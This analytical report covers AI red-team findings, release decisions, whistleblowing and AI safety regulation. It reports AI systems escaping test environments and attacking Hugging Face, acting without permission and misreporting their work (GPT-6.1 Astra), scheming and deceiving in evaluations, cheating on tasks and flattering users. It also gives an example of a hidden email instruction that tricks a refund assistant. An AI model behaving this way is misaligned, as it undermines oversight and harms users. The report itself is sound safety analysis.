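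After a repair, the red team repeats its attack, and one failed attempt is not enough to show that the repair worked. The attack originally worked 60% of the time, so a single attempt would fail 40% of the time even if the engineers had changed nothing. Five failures in a row would happen by luck only about 1% of the time (0.4^5). An attack that originally worked once in ten attempts would need 29 straight failures to bring that chance below 5%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent.

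Finally, the red team closes the finding and records which version of the assistant it tested. The owner should not close it herself, because her upcoming launch gives her a reason to close it too soon. If the shop later switches to a new model, the red team should reopen the finding, because the new model may respond differently to the same email.

### Forty findings in a log

A company that skips some of these steps can still produce impressive figures. Suppose the shop's log contains 40 findings by the end of March, and the engineers have marked 28 as fixed. The red team has retested 21 of those 28 fixes, and 3 failed.

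| Status | Findings | Share of log |
|---|---|---|
| Marked fixed, passed the retest | 18 | 45% |
| Marked fixed, failed the retest | 3 | 7.5% |
| Marked fixed, not retested | 7 | 17.5% |
| Risk accepted in writing | 5 | 12.5% |
| Repair under way | 4 | 10% |
| No owner | 3 | 7.5% |

A manager could truthfully tell the board that the engineers have marked 28 of 40 findings (70%) as fixed, but the red team has retested only 21 of those repairs and verified 18, or 45% of all findings. The share actually fixed is between 45% and 62.5%, depending on how many of the seven untested repairs work. If these fail as often as the retested ones did, one time in seven, then six of them work and the total is 24, or 60%. That estimate is fair only if the red team chose the 21 at random. If the engineers sent over their easiest repairs first, the other seven will probably fail more often.

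The percentages also give minor and severe findings equal weight. Suppose four of the 40 findings are severe: one failed its retest, one was not retested, one has no owner, and the head of payments accepted the risk of the fourth. The red team has verified repairs for 45% of all the findings, but for none of the severe ones. Managers who reward engineers for the number of findings they close encourage this, because small faults are quicker to fix. A useful summary for the board would list each severe finding separately, with its owner and the number of days it has been open.

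### Who can stop a release?

Red teams can rarely stop a release themselves. Microsoft's red team, for example, identifies risks and leaves the response to the product teams. An executive usually decides whether to release. Executives know what a delay would cost and can act within hours, but they may have promised the launch date to investors or customers.

Even in an emergency, stopping a system can take longer than detecting the problem. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. The report does not explain the delay. Staff may have needed the time to understand the alert, or to find someone with authority to stop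 an expensive run. A company can shorten that search by giving the person on duty this authority in advance.

A board committee is further from the launch schedule. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has had authority to delay releases since 2024, and the company's 2025 restructuring strengthened the committee's position. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying Politico, describes a binding agreement with California's attorney general that requires a committee to review each model's safety and security. Under the restructuring terms, the committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. But such a committee depends on staff for its information. It may meet only after the company has booked the launch event, and a summary that reads "70% fixed" gives it little reason to object.

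The remaining option is for the company to set a threshold in advance and commit to acting if a test result crosses it. The people who set it don't yet know which product it will delay, so they have less reason to make it lenient.

### What thresholds commit a company to

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, rewritten in April 2025, sets capability thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development, since it could do damage before any customer uses it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and the board's safety committee oversees the process.

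A model that crosses a risk threshold can still be released, but it needs safeguards. In early September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, which, Mint explains, means that with the right tools it could find unknown flaws and attack secure systems without human help. OpenAI released it with safeguards, in line with the framework. Somebody still had to judge whether those safeguards were sufficient, and it is much harder to set a standard for that in advance than to set a threshold for a test score.

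In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not make its safeguards keep up with its models' abilities. A rewritten version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published plans and risk reports.

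The argument for the change is that if one careful company stops, less careful ones will carry on, and the world may end up with the same models and weaker safeguards. The argument against it is that a pledge to pause is most valuable when pausing would hurt the company, as it would in a close race. OpenAI's framework has a similar exception, which lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would publicly announce any adjustment. With exceptions like these, a company's response to a model crossing a threshold depends partly on what other companies do, so an engineer who reports the crossing cannot know in advance what will follow.

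### Warnings that did not change the decision

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a red team that tried to smuggle weapons and fake bombs past airport security. Bogdan Dzakovic, one of its leaders, told the 9/11 Commission in 2003 that the team got through up to 90% of the time. He said managers ordered the team not to write up some results and not to return to badly performing airports to check for improvement. He also said the FAA then began to warn airports about tests that were meant to be undercover. If his account is right, these decisions removed much of the tests' value.

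FAA managers knew from several sources that screening was weak, and they decided how to respond, but the airlines paid for the checkpoints and ran them, usually through contractors. In 2003 the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that handles whistleblowers' complaints, announced that an investigation had substantiated gross mismanagement of the red team programme. Whether managers deliberately suppressed findings remained in dispute. Better screening might not have stopped the attacks of 11 September, because the rules at the time allowed passengers to carry knives with blades shorter than four inches.

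OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is a clearer case, because the company published its own account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update despite their concerns because its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had both gone well. None of the release tests measured sycophancy.

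The update reached users by 25 April. The updated model flattered them, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company called the launch the wrong decision and said it would in future block releases over behaviour problems even when it could not measure them well. The public has only OpenAI's summary of what the testers said, so it is hard to judge how clear their warning was. They may have reported only a vague impression, or they may have described flattery that someone then summarised vaguely.

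### Warnings that did

In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In these tests, the model schemed and deceived so often when doing so helped it reach a goal that Apollo advised against using that version inside or outside Anthropic. Anthropic published this advice in the system card for the finished model, which it released that May.

Anthropic released a later version of the model than the one Apollo had warned about, so it did not simply override the warning. It said that the early version had been too willing to follow harmful instructions and that further training had largely fixed this. Apollo's tests also put the model in extreme situations, and Apollo thought many of the attempts at deception would have failed in practice. Apollo had reported the problem, but the published evidence for the fix came mainly from Anthropic's own tests, so it remains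 unclear how well the fix worked.

The delays that OpenAI's safety committee can request are harder to assess. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until certain safeguards were in place. He would not say whether it had ever stopped a release or required changes, because its proceedings are confidential. A private request may work well, and executives may be more willing to accept one that doesn't embarrass them. But outsiders can learn little from a delay unless OpenAI names the model, the risk and the condition for release.

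The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was much more visible. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026. In internal tests, it sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release the model as planned.

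OpenAI's safety staff knew about the problem before launch, and the company scrapped the release because of it. It announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, where it would surely have liked to show off a new model. But Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that OpenAI had added two other GPT-6 models the week before and said more were coming soon. The decision is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release, but weaker evidence that they would if OpenAI had nothing else to offer.

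The dispute is mostly about who should decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), a journalist at Transformer credits OpenAI for its choice but objects that a private company should not make that decision. Jain's explanation also leaves out the harm a model can do in testing, which withholding it from customers does not prevent. OpenAI holds models to an especially high standard when it ships them to users, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running on experimental models inside the company.

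### Why warnings fail

Timing explains part of the difference between these cases. Apollo tested an early version, so Anthropic could respond with further training. The GPT-4o testers raised their doubts when the update was otherwise ready, and acting on them would have meant delaying the launch. A company can reduce this problem by scheduling time between the last test and the launch.

Ambiguous evidence is easier to dismiss, particularly when the opposing evidence is numerical. "Users preferred the new version" sounds firmer than "it felt slightly off", even though users' preferences did not address the testers' worry. The company could have tested that impression, perhaps in a day or two, by asking the testers for ten conversations that troubled them and checking how often the old and new versions produced similar ones.

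Sometimes staff agree that something is worrying but disagree about whether it is serious enough to report. OpenAI faces 41 lawsuits over a February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which the attacker killed eight people. The company had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about armed violence, but had not told the police. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), the plaintiffs say two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says it concluded that the case did not meet its threshold for notifying police, and argues that it had no legal duty to warn them.

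This report concerned a customer rather than a red-team finding, but it required the same kind of decision. The attack makes the employees' alleged advice look obviously right in hindsight, but a fair judgement would also need to consider how many similar accounts staff flagged that year and how many of those users harmed anyone. A threshold that sends every disturbing conversation to the police would expose many harmless people to investigation. But a threshold can also be too high, and a case falling below it does not show that the threshold was set correctly.

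False alarms wear people down. Suppose a monitor checks a million actions by AI agents each day, and ten of them are dangerous. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand. Staff then receive about 1,009 alerts, of which nine are real. A reviewer who opens 50 of them will probably find nothing wrong, and may reasonably start to skim. The company needs a second, more accurate check to sort the alerts, or more people to read them, because telling the reviewer to be more careful will not help much.

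Commercial deadlines can also shorten the search for risks. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a ChatGPT user's lawyers allege that Altman personally overruled his safety team before the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, and that the company squeezed months of safety testing into one week. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit. If they are accurate, the team had less time to find risks, so fewer findings would have reached the point where anyone could decide whether to act on them.

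Responsibility can be so widely shared that nobody feels obliged to act. Before September 2001, an FAA manager could say the airlines ran the airport checkpoints, an airline could say it met the FAA's rules, and a contractor could say it did what the airline paid for. Each statement was at least partly true. The same thing happens inside a company when the red team reports a flaw to engineers, the engineers wait for a product manager to set priorities, and the product manager assumes a serious flaw would have been reported to the board.

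### Should the red team have a veto?

A red team with the power to stop any release would also make mistakes, such as delaying a useful product by six months. These mistakes would be harder to see than the release of a harmful product, because few people notice the benefits they missed during a delay.

Suppose a company plans 50 releases, 5 of them dangerous, and its red team would veto 4 of the dangerous ones and 9 of the 45 sound ones. More than two thirds of the vetoes would be mistaken. The veto is still worth having if stopping four dangerous releases prevents more harm than nine needless delays cause, so a dangerous release must be more than 2.25 times as harmful as a needless delay. A model that might help someone make a weapon easily meets that threshold, but a model that is occasionally rude is much less likely to.

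Giving the red team a veto over launches would change how people behave. The team would get the blame for a disaster but not for a delay, so it would have an incentive to block launches. Engineers who fear a veto may share less with the team, and an executive who launches a bad product could say the red team let it through. But a red team without any power depends on an executive's attention, which is scarce in the week before a launch.

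A temporary hold avoids most of these problems. The red team could stop a release for, say, ten working days over a severe finding. The release could then go ahead only if a named executive repaired the flaw or accepted the risk in writing. A board committee or a regulator, rather than the executive, should decide whether to accept the few risks that would fall on the public and could not be reversed. The company could also count how many holds turned out to be justified, to see whether the red team was stopping too much or too little.

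### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

All these arrangements depend on employees who are willing to report bad news. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all publicly criticised the pace or direction of AI development. Balesni and Korbak had also argued for keeping models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check what a model is planning. Korbak has described himself as OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

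Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, gives the fullest account. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, claimed that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages on Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, who was helping METR with its investigation. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the site.

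OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described in public, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It has not publicly disclosed the other reasons.

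The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak says managers told him he was being fired because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Wang says the company cited her repeated access to an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove that access, and that she later opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

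Neither account can be verified from outside. Employers often have legal reasons not to publish evidence about former staff, and a company whose most valuable designs have leaked is entitled to investigate. But OpenAI is asking the public to believe in a serious breach that it won't describe. In thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes the company but concedes that its initial statement could fit anything from a pretext for removing critics to misconduct that left it no choice. There is some precedent for suspicion, since OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in 2024 over an alleged leak that he disputed, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

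The dismissals could silence other employees even if OpenAI's account is true. Staff saw three well-known critics leave together and don't know which conduct led to the dismissals, so their safest course is to avoid outside evaluators. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but such fear would be unsurprising.

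In their letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three dismissed researchers asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring and to support open discussion with the rest of the safety field. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They did not ask for their jobs back. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. In November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo and two others, which counts against the researchers' fear that it would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw. Apollo's agreement sets restrictive rules for contact with staff, which give employees more certainty but less freedom than before.

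### What California's whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety documents. It also protects employees who report risks, if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

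The developer may not forbid or punish protected reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company who have authority over the employee or power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel, give the person who used it monthly updates, and pass reports to officers and directors at least every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This helps the employee considerably, because companies rarely put retaliation in writing.

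The protection has gaps that matter for red teams. The list of recipients does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. A contractor who tests models, or an engineer in another department who notices a danger, may not count as a covered employee. The law also does little for a tester who reports that a product flatters lonely people, because the harm is spread over many conversations and may never amount to a single catastrophic incident. Other employment laws may help in some of these cases.

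It isn't clear how SB 53 would apply to the three researchers. Balesni says he discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and a court might treat that as a protected internal report if he reasonably believed the danger was catastrophic. Their conversations with Greenblatt seem much less likely to be protected. OpenAI would have a defence if it could prove that it would have dismissed them for mishandling secrets regardless of what they had said about safety.

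### What California alleges that OpenAI knew

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and later incidents. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it argues, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes protections when it trains and experiments with models, that it broke its own internal policies, and that it kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

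California's most important allegation for red teaming is that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had already escaped the testing environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. If OpenAI missed the signs, its monitoring did not work and nobody had a finding to act on, whereas if it ignored them, somebody had the finding and let the tests continue. Attorney General Bonta made the stronger claim in a newsletter that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only after Hugging Face informed it, which fits a failure of monitoring better than a decision to ignore a warning.

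California also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the company reported these cases itself, and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. The number still matters, because a company that knows of dozens of such cases has had many chances to ask whether its tests are safe to run. How damaging the number is depends on how many of the cases came before July and what OpenAI did after each one.

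California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation. It says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. No court had ruled on any of the claims by the end of November.

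OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. His first point has some support. METR told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on instructions telling the models how to behave (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). But if the whole industry knew about the weakness, OpenAI could have foreseen it.

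The complaint gives companies an incentive to write less down, because a written finding can later prove that they knew of a danger. Some lawyers will probably advise their clients to do so. That would be a mistake for a company that acts on its findings, since a log with an owner, a date, a repair and a passed retest is also the best evidence that it took the danger seriously.

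## What should a published risk assessment contain, and what does the law require?

A log of findings can show a court or a board that a company took a danger seriously, but customers see only what the company publishes. Suppose the online shop puts this statement on its website:

> Internal and external experts extensively red-teamed our refund assistant before launch, and we addressed the issues they found.

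All of this could be true, and a customer still could not tell how well the shop had tested the assistant or what might go wrong. "Addressed" could mean repaired, discussed or accepted. A usable record of the same exercise might look like this:

| What a reader needs to know | The shop's record |
|---|---|
| Version | The testers began with version 2.3. The shop launched version 2.4, which changed only the refund rules. |
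| Safeguards | Fraud checks were off in the first week and on in the second. |
| Testers | Four employees and two people from a security firm that the shop paid |
| Time | 200 hours, from 3 to 14 March |
| Access | The assistant's instructions and its refund tool, but not the code of the fraud checks |
| Not tested | Phone calls, attachments, and emails in any language but English |
| Found | With fraud checks off, an instruction hidden in an email triggered a wrongful refund of up to £200 in 6 of 10 attempts. |
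| Changed | A person now approves every refund above £20. The testers repeated the attack 30 times on version 2.4 and got nothing above that amount. |
| Remaining risk | Smaller refunds are still automatic. Fraud checks block an account after three in a month. The head of payments accepted this risk until 1 July. |

The record makes the shop look worse than the statement does, but a reader can use it to check the shop's reasoning. For example, a reader could object that a thief who opened 100 accounts could take £6,000 a month, even if the loss per account, three refunds of £20 or £60 in total, seems tolerable. A reader could not raise that objection from the statement alone.

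A risk assessment can easily leave unclear which version of the model was tested and which safeguards were on. Results from an early version, such as the version of Claude Opus 4 that Apollo warned about, may be a poor guide to the model after the developer has retrained it. A test with the shop's fraud checks off shows what someone can trick the assistant into doing, while a test with them on shows what a thief could get. Averaging the two results would produce a success rate that applies to neither setup.

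Companies have the least reason to disclose what they did not test. If the shop doesn't mention phone calls, many customers will assume that the testers tried them. Listing the gaps shows thieves where to look, and so would publishing the exact wording of a successful email. The shop can leave out the wording, and it can test the phone line before launch instead of hiding that it hasn't, which would be worse.

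### System cards, risk reports and incident reports

AI developers publish this kind of information in several documents with different purposes. A system card comes out with a model and describes its tests, known risks and safeguards. Customers and researchers use it to find out what the model does. In a risk report, the developer makes a case for how large a risk is and why it is acceptable. The report may cover several models and can be written before or after a launch. Its main readers are the people who have to accept or challenge that judgement, such as directors, outside reviewers and regulators. An incident report describes something that has gone wrong. It usually goes to an authority first, within days, so that the authority can respond before anyone fully understands the cause.

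The shop would report in its system card that the hidden instruction worked in 6 of 10 attempts. In its risk report, it would argue that thieves will take less than £1,000 a month, because fraud checks limit each account and a person approves large refunds. If thieves then took £6,000 in May, the incident report would show that some part of the argument was wrong. A system card can contain hundreds of test results without explaining which support the conclusion. A risk report has to explain how the results lead to the conclusion, so critics can challenge a particular step.

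Anthropic released its first such report in October 2025, on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work or escape their control. It described the report as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy. A LessWrong post, *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, describes the conclusion as unsurprising but the report as an important precedent, because no developer had previously published anything so close to a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

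### METR's review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic wrote another sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. It concluded that the risk of the model's own misaligned actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It considered eight ways this could happen. For example, the model might plant weaknesses in code, poison the training data of later models, or copy itself out of the company and run independently. Anthropic also made four general claims that would make all eight less likely. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged each claim separately:

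| Anthropic's claim | METR's view | A main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Its current training is relatively unlikely to give a model dangerous, coherent goals of its own | Agreed | The model sometimes cheats, which is weak evidence of some unwanted goals |
| Its tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agreed | Anthropic never specified how much misbehaviour would count as evidence |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from these tests | Uncertain | The model may recognise that a test scenario is artificial |
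| The model's limited ability to reason secretly and carry out long plans makes ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | Agreed | Anthropic had few direct measurements of secret reasoning at full strength |

METR agreed with the overall conclusion and with Anthropic's assessment of five of the eight pathways. It mostly agreed about the other three, but thought Anthropic's assessment of them relied too much on the tests in the third row. If a model behaves well because it knows someone is testing it, more tests of the same kind add little. METR had also seen behaviour that these tests had not caught. While measuring the models' abilities, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which the earlier Opus 4.5 did. The comparison is rough because METR had not run or checked the two models in the same way.

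METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It wrote in the risk report that none of them believed better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But Anthropic had disclosed in the system card that three had first called this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up.

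The staff who at first gave the worrying answer may have misunderstood the question. But METR pointed out that the follow-up might have pressured them, and Anthropic had not described it in enough detail for anyone to tell. METR considered the wording a minor issue and the reliance on a survey a much larger one. It recommended tests that could rule out dangerous abilities, which it thought were still feasible. Anyone who read only the risk report would have missed that nearly a third of the staff surveyed had first given the worrying answer.

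Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

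METR's review led Anthropic to improve a report it had already published. METR received a draft on 11 February, asked more than two dozen questions and sent its comments two weeks later. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions on 12 March. Anthropic had not yet updated the public report to match the revision, but METR expected it to. Readers can compare the two reviews to see which objections led to changes. However, Anthropic could have vetoed their publication, so it might have blocked a harsher review.

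By then, customers had been using the model for weeks without major incidents, and METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion without that evidence. Nobody had that evidence when deciding whether to release the model, and a few weeks is too short a period to learn much about the risk of a rare catastrophe.

Anthropic also published a broader risk report dated February 2026, and METR again questioned its survey evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* cited METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also said Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before being able to fully automate it. The two reviews show how much an outsider can find in a report that already looks thorough, though they cover only one company and cannot show how well other developers'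 reports would withstand review.

### How good is disclosure across the industry?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues made an early attempt to find out what AI companies meant by red teaming. They surveyed the research literature and compared the scope, structure and criteria of recent industry exercises. They concluded that red teaming might be useful as a broad label for ways of reducing harm, and that companies might do it well in private. But they warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk, on the basis of public definitions, came close to "security theater". They presented their recommendations as a set of questions for people planning a red-team exercise. The survey covers the industry before 2024, when most companies had only just begun to publish such work, so it is better evidence of how the problem began than of current practice.

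*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their main model, what it can do and how people use it. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Its researchers suggest that these five want to avoid a low score but have little incentive to earn a high one.

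The fall of about 17 points probably overstates how much companies changed. For 2025 the researchers added new indicators and companies they had not scored before, so the averages are not fully comparable. Companies that wrote their own transparency reports and engaged with the researchers also scored considerably higher, so the score partly reflects effort spent on the index. IBM and the other two leaders sell mainly to businesses, whose purchasing departments may demand such information.

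A good score also does not mean that a model is safe or well tested. A company could get credit for disclosing that it spent only ten hours on red teaming. Because the index also covers subjects such as training data and computing power, a company can get a high total despite a poor account of risk. A customer interested in risk should look at the individual answers.

### European law

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act (2024) contains the most direct legal duty to red-team an AI model. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models against theft. These duties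 have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since August 2026.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out the Act's requirements in more detail and gives developers who choose to sign it a recognised way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way. Signatories write a safety framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model around the time of its launch, explaining why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They also use independent external evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified. They must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

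The public gets much less than the AI Office. The code requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out commercial secrets. The AI Office may therefore receive something close to a company's full record while the public sees little more than a summary. This is defensible if the office has enough skilled staff to challenge what it receives, but the public cannot easily judge whether it does.

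### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed laws on the most powerful models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), they share a template that began with California's SB 53. The laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and place the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Only SB 53 was in force in December 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

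New York's law, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), shows how the template works. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it handles ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased models. When it launches a model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, it must normally send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of its models.

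A system card can serve as the transparency report in both New York and Illinois, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains, so developers don't have to write a separate one. But the New York provisions do not require developers to report how long the testers worked, what access they had, what they left out or whether anyone retested the fixes. The provisions also cover only catastrophic risks, so developers need not publish a summary of tests for bad medical advice or unequal treatment of customers.

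The law leaves the choice of tests to the developer, then requires the developer to follow its own framework. This gives careful companies a reason to keep their promises vague. A company that promises 200 hours of outside testing and delivers 150 has broken its framework and could pay a penalty, while one that promises "appropriate testing" and delivers 20 hours has probably broken nothing. New York also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith, but it is much easier to prove that a stated number of hours is false than to prove that a model was not tested "extensively". A regulation that required every developer to state the same basic facts, such as the hours of testing and the access testers had, would remove the advantage of being vague.

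Penalties in New York can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A first penalty would be at most about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue just above $500 million, and far less for the largest developers, who may care more about the embarrassment of a public case than about the money.

New York's rule on redactions is better than the terms some evaluators have accepted, because readers can at least see that something is missing. A developer may remove text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

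The incident reports and summaries of internal risk that developers send to New York State are exempt from its freedom of information law. From 2028, the responsible office will send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymised and combined information about incidents. Confidentiality may encourage developers to report more frankly, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the office acted on a warning.

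Developers in New York must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California allows 15 days for an ordinary report, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes. A shorter deadline helps the state respond but leads to more guesses in the reports, so New York lets developers amend them later.

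The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Three of its four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, for which New York uses the same thresholds as California. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face apparently caused none of these. If New York's law had been in force, the attack would probably have counted only under the fourth category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could dispute each of these conditions, so a developer could have a plausible reason not to report one of the most serious incidents of the year.

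New York has also set up a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help review the frameworks that companies submit. Its work could give the state the technical knowledge to recognise weak frameworks. How much the centre learns about unreleased models will depend on the access it gets.

### Audits in Illinois and two California bills

From 1 January 2028, large developers covered by the Illinois law must undergo an independent audit of their compliance every year, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits under its own law. A summary of the Illinois law by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, says that the auditor must have no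 financial interest in the developer, and that the developer must publish a summary of the audit and a redacted version of the full report within 30 days.

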